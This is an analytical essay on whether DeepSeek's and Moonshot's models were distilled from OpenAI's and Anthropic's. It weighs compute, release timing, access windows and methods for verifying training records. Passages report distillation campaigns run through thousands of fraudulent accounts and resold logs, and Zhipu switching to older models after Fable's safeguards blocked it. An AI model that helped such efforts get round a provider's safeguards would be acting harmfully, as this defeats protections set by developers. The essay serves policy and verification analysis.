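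A better version of the accusation would be that V3 performs too well for its training compute. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute as V3 and does clearly worse on benchmarks. Training on a stronger model's answers could explain this difference, because a model learns more per token from cleaner and more instructive text.

A model's design can also lower its training cost, and V3's design is public. Llama 3 70B is a dense model, which means it uses all of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses about one in 18. A dense model with V3's 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times the compute on the same data, which at the same speed would have cost nearly $100 million. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because the dense model would probably also be better than V3, but it shows that activating only part of a model can save a developer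 a lot of money.

The 8-bit arithmetic saved time and memory. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead, so that it could learn more from each passage of text, and found that this improved the model's benchmark results. Multi-head latent attention compresses the data the model stores about earlier text. It mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run, though DeepSeek's experiments suggested that it also improved quality.

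DeepSeek had introduced several of these ideas with V2 in the first half of 2024, months before OpenAI unveiled o1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had no reason to make excuses for a Chinese competitor, wrote in January 2025 that V3's cost was about what one would expect given the steady fall in the price of training. If he is right, a skilled independent developer had a fairly high chance of being able to build V3, and its low cost should raise the odds of copying only slightly.

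The efficient design does not explain all of V3's advantage. Epoch AI suspected that DeepSeek also had better data than Meta, but had little information about it. Better data might mean better-filtered web pages or text from a stronger model. An accuser can still point to this part of the advantage, though no one can work out its size from a computing budget.

### Four months from o1 to R1

The argument from speed rests on how soon DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model of this kind sold to the public. DeepSeek released its own preview within ten weeks and a full competitor in a little over four months.

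| Date | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | – |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite preview | 69 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 105 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |

DeepSeek released V3 before R1 and built R1 on V3's base model, but it also used an R1-series model to improve V3 before releasing it. So DeepSeek already had a working reasoning model, perhaps a small one, by December. Pretraining and context extension took at least 56 days, so V3's pretraining must have begun by about the end of October. It may well have begun earlier, since DeepSeek gives the base model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024.

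If that cutoff is correct, V3's base model contains no text from o1, which came out two months later. That would narrow the accusation, since o1 could then have contributed only to DeepSeek's post-training. The base model could easily contain answers from GPT-4, which had been public since March 2023. Most of the American models that the agencies list as DeepSeek's targets, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are newer than both V3 and R1 and could only have contributed to later versions.

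For post-training, 130 days was plenty of time. R1-Zero and R1 together took less than 12 days of computing once the base model was ready, so DeepSeek could have done this work with or without o1's help. DeepSeek had also published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it used for R1, in February 2024, which makes its speed less suspicious than if it had started from nothing on 12 September. The release of o1-preview then showed developers everywhere that long reasoning trained by reinforcement learning was worth pursuing, and they could act on that without using any of OpenAI's outputs.

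R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek could have succeeded without copying another model's answers. Its training used no example answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked whether each final result was right, such as by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. The training algorithm, GRPO, then adjusted the model's weights to favour answers that scored above the average of the 16. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

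The finished R1 scored 79.8%, and OpenAI reported 79.2% for o1. A model that had not imitated anyone's worked solutions after pretraining therefore had nearly all of R1's ability on this test. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, the resulting model scored only 59%. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks then raised the score to 74%, and later training brought it to 79.8%.

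These are DeepSeek's own measurements, but other groups have tried the recipe. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the Nature paper, told Scientific American that their attempts suggest the recipe is probably good enough without OpenAI's examples, though he could not be completely sure DeepSeek had not used any. Successful replications make it more likely that a developer could have produced R1 independently, so its speed is much weaker evidence of copying than it seemed. They cannot show whether DeepSeek worked independently, because a developer with a good recipe may still use a teacher model to save time.

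### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek answered the accusation during peer review of the Nature paper. Its researchers told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported.

DeepSeek was more forthcoming about the base model. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* says that V3's pretraining data consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added. DeepSeek acknowledges, however, that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learned indirectly. It says it did not intentionally include any such text in the final phase of pretraining, where developers usually put their best data.

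This amounts to admitting a kind of accidental distillation. By 2024 people had posted so much of ChatGPT's writing online that any developer who collected web pages, American developers included, would have picked some up. Accidental distillation also gives an innocent explanation for some resemblances between DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's. How much V3 learned this way is unknown, since "significant" could mean a thousandth of the data or a twentieth. The word "intentionally" matters too, because a developer that favours pages with clear, well-organised answers to mathematical questions will collect more chatbot writing than one that picks pages at random, even if nobody intended it.

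DeepSeek's two statements cover pretraining and R1's reasoning examples, but not the fine-tuning of V3. R1's fine-tuning set also includes about 178,000 general examples, on tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and DeepSeek took some of them from V3's fine-tuning set. The general examples make up 22% of the examples in R1's set but only 6% of the tokens, because their answers are short. DeepSeek says that its own models and human annotators produced much of the data for R1, but it does not say in the supplement who or what wrote the answers for V3. If DeepSeek deliberately used GPT-4's outputs, V3's fine-tuning set would be a natural place for them, and both statements could still be true.

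The referees could not close this gap. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who was one of them, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve its algorithms (Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*). Others can try out an algorithm, as Tunstall's examples show, but they can't test a statement about where the data came from that way, and DeepSeek did not publish the data. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which grades AI companies on their openness, quotes DeepSeek's passage about OpenAI-generated answers but still gives the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires its data.

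## The case that only training records can settle a model's origin

The referees of DeepSeek's Nature paper could check its method but had to take the company's word about its data. On a third view of these disputes, outsiders are usually in that position, and release dates and computing budgets can rule out only a few extreme accusations, such as that a developer pretrained a base model on the answers of a rival released two weeks earlier. Most accusations are less extreme, and someone has to examine the developer's training records to settle them.

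Nathan Lambert comes closest to holding this view. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that much of what people call distillation consists of "complex, multi-stage processes that muddle the exact impact" of the teacher model. In an earlier Interconnects post, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert doubted that the benefit to Chinese developers would be "easy to measure in a time gap", meaning the months by which their models trail American ones. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, thinks that "we don't know enough about how much distillation contributes" and wants a US government testing centre to study it. Neither claims that only training records could settle a dispute over a model's origin.

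### How a pipeline hides its teacher

Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is only "the start of a long, strenuous process". A developer might train on about a million prompts with good answers, generate more examples, discard the bad ones and train again. Large-scale reinforcement learning follows. By the end, the teacher's text may be a small part of what shaped the model, and an outsider who has only the finished model, its release date and its budget cannot trace the model back to that text.

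It's also hard to guess which teacher a copier would choose. Open research groups keep finding that the newest and strongest model is not necessarily the best teacher. In *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand discuss a leading open collection of reasoning examples whose answers come from QwQ-32B, by now a very old reasoning model. Many people, including Lambert, have tried and failed to do better with a stronger teacher. Developers can also use strong open-weight models as teachers, without secret access to Claude or GPT. Because of this "teacher ambiguity", as Lambert calls it, a new model's high quality is poor evidence that it came from any particular source.

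If copiers often use older models, the time between the latest American and Chinese releases may have little to do with the copying. Lambert accepts the narrow timing argument about Kimi K3 and thinks Fable "likely had no impact" on it as a teacher. But Lambert also thinks Chinese developers use strong models such as Claude Opus, an older Anthropic line, for some of their fine-tuning examples.

### A short interval in numbers

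A small calculation shows how both opinions can be right. Suppose a developer releases a model very soon after a rival's latest, and an outsider considers four possible histories for it. The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate the argument. Each likelihood is the probability of so short an interval between the two releases if that history is true.

| History | Probability before | Likelihood of a short interval | Product | Probability after |
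|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Older teacher, used in post-training | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Newest teacher, used for the base model | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newest teacher, used in a late pass | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.83, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The chance that the developer used the newest teacher falls from 0.20 to 0.04. The chance that it distilled from any teacher falls only from 0.70 to about 0.64, because most of the probability taken from the newest teacher moves to the older one.

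Completely ruling out the newest teacher would not lower the chance of some distillation much further. If the late pass were impossible too, it would still be 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63.

This result depends heavily on the older teacher's starting probability. Swapping the second and third starting probabilities gives the older teacher 0.1 and the newest teacher's use for the base model 0.5. The same short interval then cuts the chance of distillation from 0.70 to 0.30. Those starting probabilities would suit a dispute over an ability that only one model had, but not the dispute over Kimi K3, where older American models are among the alleged teachers.

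Suppose the model was also cheap to build, and that 80% of copiers but only 60% of independent developers could have built it on that budget. The chance of distillation then rises from 0.64 back to its original 0.70. The defender's argument from dates and the accuser's argument from cost are both sound, but together they leave an outsider no better able to tell whether the developer distilled.

### What a record would have to contain

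A training record can be better evidence, but its value depends almost entirely on how hard it is to fake, because a developer that distilled its model would have to forge one. If a forged record had a 1% chance of passing a check and an honest one always passed, a pass would lower the probability of distillation from 0.70 to about 0.02. If a forgery had a 50% chance of passing, the probability would fall only to 0.54.

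The origin of Nvidia's Nemotron models is easy to establish because Nvidia publishes their post-training data, which few developers do. Lambert can therefore state in Interconnects that the latest ones are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, without having to infer it from a release date.

The records a developer needs depend on the accusation. A developer accused of copying weights needs saved weights that lead in an unbroken series from random numbers to the finished model. A developer accused of distillation needs a complete list of the training data. A teacher model that only graded the student's answers would not appear in that list, so the developer would also have to keep a log of what did the grading.

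A list of training data also doesn't show who wrote it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) says that "verification of training is hollow without credible claims about the data". A search of V3's pretraining data would presumably find the OpenAI answers that came in with its web pages, whether or not DeepSeek had sent OpenAI any questions. To tell whether DeepSeek also got answers directly from OpenAI, a checker would need the scripts that produced or collected each part of the data, and probably the bills for any outside model.

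Even a perfect record also wouldn't show how much of a model's ability came from the teacher, so it couldn't settle an accuser's claim that the model owes its quality to theirs. To measure that, the developer would have to repeat the later training without the teacher's answers and compare the two models. Lambert doesn't know whether fine-tuning an Olmo model on Claude's or Gemini's hidden reasoning would make it smarter. Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, doubts in the same conversation that anyone will publish such a comparison, because it would show how they had extracted the answers.

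Evidence other than training records can also settle a model's origin. When both models' weights are available, comparing them can expose copying without the developer's cooperation. People can also admit how a model was made. At the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Musk's company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied that AI companies generally distil each other. Asked whether that was a yes, he said "Partly" (Interconnects quotes the exchange).

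### Re-running parts of the training

Researchers have tried for several years to design training records that a checker doesn't have to take on trust. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that the developer save the weights at intervals and log the data used in between. A checker picks an interval, loads the weights from its start, trains on the logged data, and compares the result with the weights saved at the end. The checker allows a small tolerance because rounding on the chips makes the two differ slightly. Checking a few intervals takes far less computing than repeating the whole run.

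Training records were meant to prove that someone had done the work of training a model. A thief who had only the finished weights would have to invent the records. Jia and colleagues defined a dishonest forgery as one that takes less computing than honest training, since a forger who has to do all the work gains little. Other researchers later produced such forgeries. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that forged logs can pass the original check with less computing than honest training takes.

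Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set a stricter standard for governments that want to check large training runs. Shavit assumed that a cheat might pay double the cost of the original run to conceal it. The same assumption suits a company that could lose its export licences or customers. In this scheme, the chips save samples of the weights, and the developer must later produce the true training history that leads to them. Shavit also suggested generating every run's starting weights from a short declared number, so that a developer that had started from a rival's weights could not pass them off as random.

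The scheme is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data as it trains. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend one of the main safeguards to that case. The gap was modest in 2023, but it is serious for a model such as K3, whose post-training relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) still recommends re-running random intervals of training to check what a developer has declared. It warns, however, that a matching result proves little if the developer's submitted code does not really train the model, so the checker has to read the code as well as run it.

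Nguyen and colleagues combine re-running with dated fingerprints. At the end of each pass through the data, the developer lodges a fingerprint of its saved weights on a public ledger. Only then does a random draw decide which segments the checker will re-run, so the developer can't prepare just those. The chance of catching a forgery is at least

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

where s is the share of segments that the developer fabricated and k is the number that the checker re-runs. If a tenth are fabricated, 44 checks give a 99% chance of hitting at least one.

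A short pass late in training is much harder to catch this way. A billion tokens hidden in a record of 15.5 trillion would make up about 0.006% of it, and a checker who sampled evenly would need about 71,000 checks for the same 99% chance of finding them. Concentrating on the last stages of training would make more sense, because they are often short enough to repeat in full and most plausible accounts of distillation involve them.

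Nguyen and colleagues tested their system only on models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. A full check cost 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as training the model again, mainly because the checker also trained a reference model to learn what normal training looks like. On DeepSeek's figures for V3, that would be $8 million to $13 million. The reference model helped to detect some kinds of tampering, but none of the statistical tests the researchers tried could tell fabricated runs from honest ones. Re-running segments of the training did distinguish them, and took under 1.5 seconds per submission. A dispute about a model's origin therefore mostly needs the re-runs rather than the more expensive reference model, although re-running even one segment for a model like K3 would take a large cluster.

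Storage would also be difficult at that size. The system saves disk space by letting the developer delete most of its saved weights after each pass through the data. Language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once, so the developer would have to submit fingerprints and delete files much more often than once per pass.

### Detecting data that the developer left out

Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a test in 2023 that takes less computing. A language model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on, so the weights saved on a given day should do unusually well on the data logged for that day. A checker can test this without repeating any training.

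The test has a gap that is critical in distillation disputes. A developer that wanted to hide a teacher could log all its other data truthfully and leave out the teacher's answers. The model would still remember the logged data. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) compared the test with their own method and found that the test could not reliably detect added data.

The system logs every update to the weights. Each entry holds fingerprints of the weights before and after the update, of the batch of data, and of the optimiser's state (the running totals that guide each step). A digital signature ties each entry to the previous one. Every update must begin with the weights that the last one produced, so an undeclared update leaves a break in the log. The system also repeats a random sample of updates, 1% in the main tests, to confirm that the declared data produces the declared change.

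Liu and Sharma tried this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It caught added, removed and substituted text almost every time, in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. For the largest model, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. If V3's pretraining had slowed by the same proportion, it would have taken 64 days instead of 54 and cost about $1 million more. That is a small cost for settling a dispute with the US government, but V3 has more than 300 times as many parameters as the largest model tested, so its overhead might be different.

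The certificate also lets a checker test whether a particular text was in the training data. An accuser could submit answers from its own usage logs and learn whether a rival developer had trained on them. The developer would not have to reveal the rest of its data. But the test searches for matching text, so a developer that had rewritten the answers before training on them would probably pass.

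The program that signs the entries is a weak point because it runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the developer can neither alter nor imitate it. That assumption is fair for academics competing on a leaderboard, one of the uses Liu and Sharma have in mind. It is much less safe for a company like DeepSeek, whose engineers write their own low-level software and would have months to study the program.

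### Cryptographic proofs and their price

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the developer's machines. It is a mathematical certificate that a computer carried out a given calculation correctly, and it can keep the inputs secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a proof of training covers every step of each update, from processing the data to changing the weights. The developer first commits to its data and weights, and can later combine the proofs for all the updates into one.

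These proofs take an enormous amount of computing. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that takes just under a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the active parameters, one update of DeepSeek's R1-Zero would take about an hour to prove. Proving all 10,400 steps of its reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek completed in 8.3 days, would take well over a year. That estimate is crude and probably too low, since it ignores the length of R1-Zero's answers.

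Not everyone thinks zero-knowledge proofs of training require too much computation to be practical. Pierre Peigné, Ky Nguyen and Paul Wang titled their 2026 paper *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the natural starting point is fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the large base model unchanged. A proof of that fine-tuning could cover a suspicious final stage, but it would leave the base model's history unproved.

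Auditors could also use proofs to answer narrower questions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that it trained the weights on that dataset. Auditors can later request the result of any calculation on the dataset and weights. In principle, an auditor could find out how many training examples carry a particular company's watermark without reading any of them, and so test Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark about watermarks.

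Even a developer that never used Claude might refuse to take part. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training hide the data and the model but not the training process, which is often a trade secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an AI system could examine the sensitive material and release only a harmless conclusion. It estimates that this is one to four years away and cautions that a model capable of the work might not be trustworthy. In a dispute with Anthropic, the two sides would also have trouble agreeing on which model to use.

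### Fingerprints lodged in advance

A much simpler precaution needs no new cryptography. A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the string, and nobody can recover the file from the string. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends that developers place hashes of their training datasets in a public log before training begins. Entries can be added to the log but not changed, so a developer cannot later pass off a different dataset as the one it logged.

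If Moonshot had published a hash of K3's base weights in early June 2026, before anyone outside Anthropic is likely to have used Fable much, it could have shown the weights file to a neutral expert in July. The expert could have checked that the file matched the hash, which would have proved that the weights were at least several weeks old. Comparing them with the released K3 would then have shown whether Moonshot built one from the other. This would have replaced the guesswork about chips and tokens with almost no effort or expense, and Moonshot would have had to publish only the hash, a single line of characters.

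A hash proves only that a file existed by a certain date. The developer might have trained on a second file that it never registered, or registered a dozen versions and disclosed only the most convenient one. Nguyen and colleagues guard against selective disclosure by keeping every registered attempt on the ledger, including the rejected ones. Registration helps only developers who do it before anyone accuses them. The Korean company Upstage published its training logs after an accusation, so a sceptic could ask whether it had edited them.

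### Assessors inside the laboratories

In late 2026, two American developers began letting outsiders see the kind of material that makes up a training history. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was getting access much like an employee's. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, such as compute and training information. The evaluators would see such material and share their reasoned conclusions.

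OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under those terms, the assessors may get weights saved during training, source code, training data, and conversations with the engineers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs. Someone checking a model's origin would ask for much the same things.

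But OpenAI has not asked anyone to do that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working for four months on whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in one large reinforcement learning run. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had said he would grant.

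The limits matter more for provenance than for safety. If an assessor finds a model misbehaving in a selected set of training runs, that finding holds regardless of what the company left out. But to confirm that a developer did not use a rival's answers, the assessor has to know that the records are complete. OpenAI gives Apollo Research "selected" models and saved weights and "relevant" training data, and even an honest selection can't support a conclusion about the material OpenAI didn't share.

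An assessor such as METR could publish its conclusion about a model's origin even if most of the evidence stayed confidential. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* and disclosed that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", but METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely. In a dispute over a model's origin, the conclusion is a sentence or two, such as "the developer trained this model from random weights and we found no text from Claude in its data". The public would have to trust the assessor's judgement without seeing most of the evidence, as it does with a financial audit.

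Apollo Research also has a rule that would suit such an inquiry. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that. So if an engineer told Apollo that nobody had used a rival's model, OpenAI could either formally attest to that or decline, and Apollo could disclose the refusal.

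Assessors with full access to the data, the saved weights and the purchasing records could probably confirm most of a training history, especially if the developer had lodged hashes during training. At present, though, assessors work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, the alleged victims in the disputes over K3 and R1, while the records that would settle those disputes belong to Moonshot and DeepSeek.

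## When the accused developer had access to the alleged source

Randy Xia's joke about building K3 in 15 days counts from 1 July 2026, when Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available worldwide in its second release. The first release was three weeks earlier, and older Claude models had been on sale for much longer. A fair access window begins when the accused developer could first get the alleged source model's answers by any route, which may be before or after the release date people remember.

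### Released, withdrawn and restored

Anthropic launched Fable on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* described it as "available everywhere today", and AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced it to its customers the same day. On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that it had to disable the model for all customers to comply, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable on its own services on 1 July and promised to restore it on other companies' cloud platforms as soon as it could.

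All of this was public when Xia wrote. A week earlier, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) had mentioned that Fable arrived in June.

Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Fable's first release. Fable was running for about 18 of those days, three in June and 15 in July. A developer could collect Fable's answers only while the service was running, but one that had saved some by 12 June could have trained on them throughout the suspension.

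A few customers had access to Fable before 9 June, and in April Anthropic had given a small group of security partners Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class. However, Anthropic's September report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company has seen no attempts to distil the restricted Mythos models. Without evidence of a leak, 9 June is the earliest date on which it is reasonable to assume Moonshot had access to Fable.

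Moonshot's access may also have begun later. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Moonshot would have needed an intermediary. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, wrote on 3 July that the Chinese grey market was probably already working to supply Fable. An intermediary with working Claude accounts could have offered Fable on the first day, but one that had to set up new accounts might have missed the three days in June.

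### What the earlier date changes

Under the same assumptions, pretraining K3 in 37 days instead of 15 would take about 7,600 to 14,600 H100-class chips instead of 18,700 to 36,100. If Moonshot had set aside ten of those days for post-training, it would have needed 10,400 to 20,100 chips, compared with 56,000 to 108,000 for the 15-day window. The argument from chips is therefore much weaker than Xia made it sound.

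Getting enough of Fable's answers is still a serious obstacle. To get even a tenth of K3's pretraining data from Fable (1.55 trillion tokens, on the low estimate), Moonshot would have had to collect about a million tokens a second for all 18 days. Moonshot might have been able to afford the tokens, which would have cost about $78 million at Anthropic's price of $50 per million output tokens. Uren reports that Chinese users pay as much as 70–90% less than official prices, and Moonshot had raised $2 billion in May, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026).

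Anthropic's own figures make pretraining on Fable look even less likely. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, across all Claude models. If the answers averaged about 5,400 tokens, like the examples in R1's fine-tuning set, they would total roughly 120 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the low estimate for K3's pretraining data. This comparison would not hold if Moonshot obtained far more than Anthropic noticed.

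The June date matters most for post-training. Counting from 1 July, Moonshot hardly had time to use Fable's answers in K3's main fine-tuning and then complete the later stages that Kimi describes. If it had saved the answers by 12 June, it would have had 34 days. In the largest campaign Anthropic has measured, traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Three days at that rate would have produced about 9 million, more than ten times the number of examples DeepSeek used to teach its smaller models to reason. There is no public evidence that Moonshot collected anywhere near this many exchanges in June, but the dates do not rule it out.

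Fable's safeguards may have limited what anyone could copy from it. Anthropic launched the model with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each request. According to Anthropic's launch post, when the classifiers flag a request as part of a distillation attempt, Opus 4.8 answers it instead and Anthropic tells the user. A developer that tried to copy Fable might therefore have collected a mix of Fable's and Opus's answers. A count of requests sent to Fable would also overstate how many it answered.

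### Teachers that were never withdrawn

The order of 12 June covered Fable and Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, its flagship until Fable came out. Moonshot also appears to have been using Claude long before the order. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February, Anthropic (2026) attributed over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot.

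| Alleged teacher | Start of the window | Days until K3's launch | H100-class chips needed to pretrain K3 in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models covered by the February disclosure | before 23 February | at least 143 | at most 2,000–3,800 |
| Fable, from its first release | 9 June | 37 | 7,600–14,600 |
| Fable, from its return | 1 July | 15 | 18,700–36,100 |

The timing argument does not work for the older models, because a cluster about the size of the one DeepSeek used for V3 could have pretrained K3 within the window.

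A developer may even prefer an older teacher. Anthropic says that Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.AI, tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. This fits Lambert's observation that outsiders cannot assume a copier chose the newest model as its teacher.

### Answers bought from somebody else

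A developer can also train on Claude's answers without sending Claude a request. Some intermediaries that sell access to Claude in China save their customers' conversations, and Uren reports that they sell these logs to model makers. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts from data vendors. It also says that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, set up its own access service through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' questions and the American models' replies.

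When a vendor resells a model's answers, the start of a developer's access window is hard to date. The vendor may have collected the answers months before the sale, and the developer can acquire them all in an afternoon. The provider's logs then show accounts belonging to the vendor or to ordinary customers, and may not show the developer that trains on the answers.

A teacher's text can also reach a model indirectly, through another model's output. Gordon reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its model Inkling, released on 15 July. If Moonshot trained K2.5 on Claude's answers, Inkling may have learned something from Claude even if Thinking Machines never used Claude. Nobody could tell from release dates or access logs how much it learned.

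### What Anthropic saw in February

Unlike release dates, a provider's logs record actual requests. In February Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges by three Chinese laboratories, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. None of the three immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment, according to Babu in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*.

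The accounts did not carry the laboratories' names, so Anthropic had to work out who controlled them. It relied on network addresses, technical details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. For Moonshot, these details matched the public profiles of senior staff. For DeepSeek, Anthropic says it traced accounts to individual researchers.

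### Timing as evidence of who was responsible

Timing also helped Anthropic identify the developers. DeepSeek's accounts sent requests in a coordinated pattern and shared payment methods, which suggested a single operator. In MiniMax's case, Anthropic found that the timing of the activity matched the company's public product roadmap.

The value of such a match depends on how many other companies would also have matched. If a quarter of the developers that might have controlled the accounts had planned a launch that fitted the traffic, the match would multiply the odds that MiniMax was responsible by at most four. Chinese developers release models often, so a roadmap is more useful for checking technical evidence than for finding a suspect.

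Anthropic detected the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could watch whether the release followed. This was an advantage over starting from a finished model, because an investigator who did that could search months of traffic for whichever burst fitted best. But Anthropic published its account only after the release and gave no dates for the traffic, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

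When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This hardly helps to identify MiniMax, since any customer who wants the best model might do the same, but it shows that large-scale collection can begin within a day of a release. A developer with a similar operation could have been collecting Fable's answers by 10 June.

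Anthropic draws a bolder conclusion from timing in the case of Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company. Most of Xiaomi's requests to Claude began just as a free trial of Xiaomi's own model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi may have offered the trial to gather conversations to send to Claude. But companies often give away new products to attract users, so Xiaomi could have offered the trial for that reason and decided later what to do with the conversations.

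### The later accusations

In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaign as Anthropic described it ended four days before Fable's launch, so the answers must have come from older models.

By September, Anthropic was attributing to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges made between May and July. This period overlaps with the earlier campaign, but even if all 28.8 million of that campaign's exchanges fell in May and early June, some 122 million would remain for the next eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day. The earlier campaign averaged 640,000 a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its use of Claude or Anthropic had since linked more accounts to the company. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, and each count depends on a judgement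 about who owned which accounts.

The US agencies' advisory of 8 September names six companies, and Anthropic's September report names seven. The lists have five companies in common.

| Company | Anthropic's February count | Anthropic's September count | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May–July | distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May–July | distilled 18 US models, from mid-2025 or earlier |
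| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | distilled 12 US models, late 2024 to mid-2025 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | – | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given | distilled Claude and Gemini models in late 2025 |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | not named |
| SenseTime | – | no count given | not named |
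| StepFun | – | not named | distilled Claude and GPT models, late 2025 to early 2026 |

The September counts cover very different lengths of time. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but it averages about 250,000 exchanges a day, compared with about 860,000 for DeepSeek.

The NSA, CISA and FBI give only rough amounts. They attribute "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" to all six companies together, and billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data to Zhipu. The Next Web reports that the agencies also attribute millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT to Moonshot. The agencies explicitly allege that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model", but they don't say when Moonshot did this, how much of the data came from Fable or how they know.

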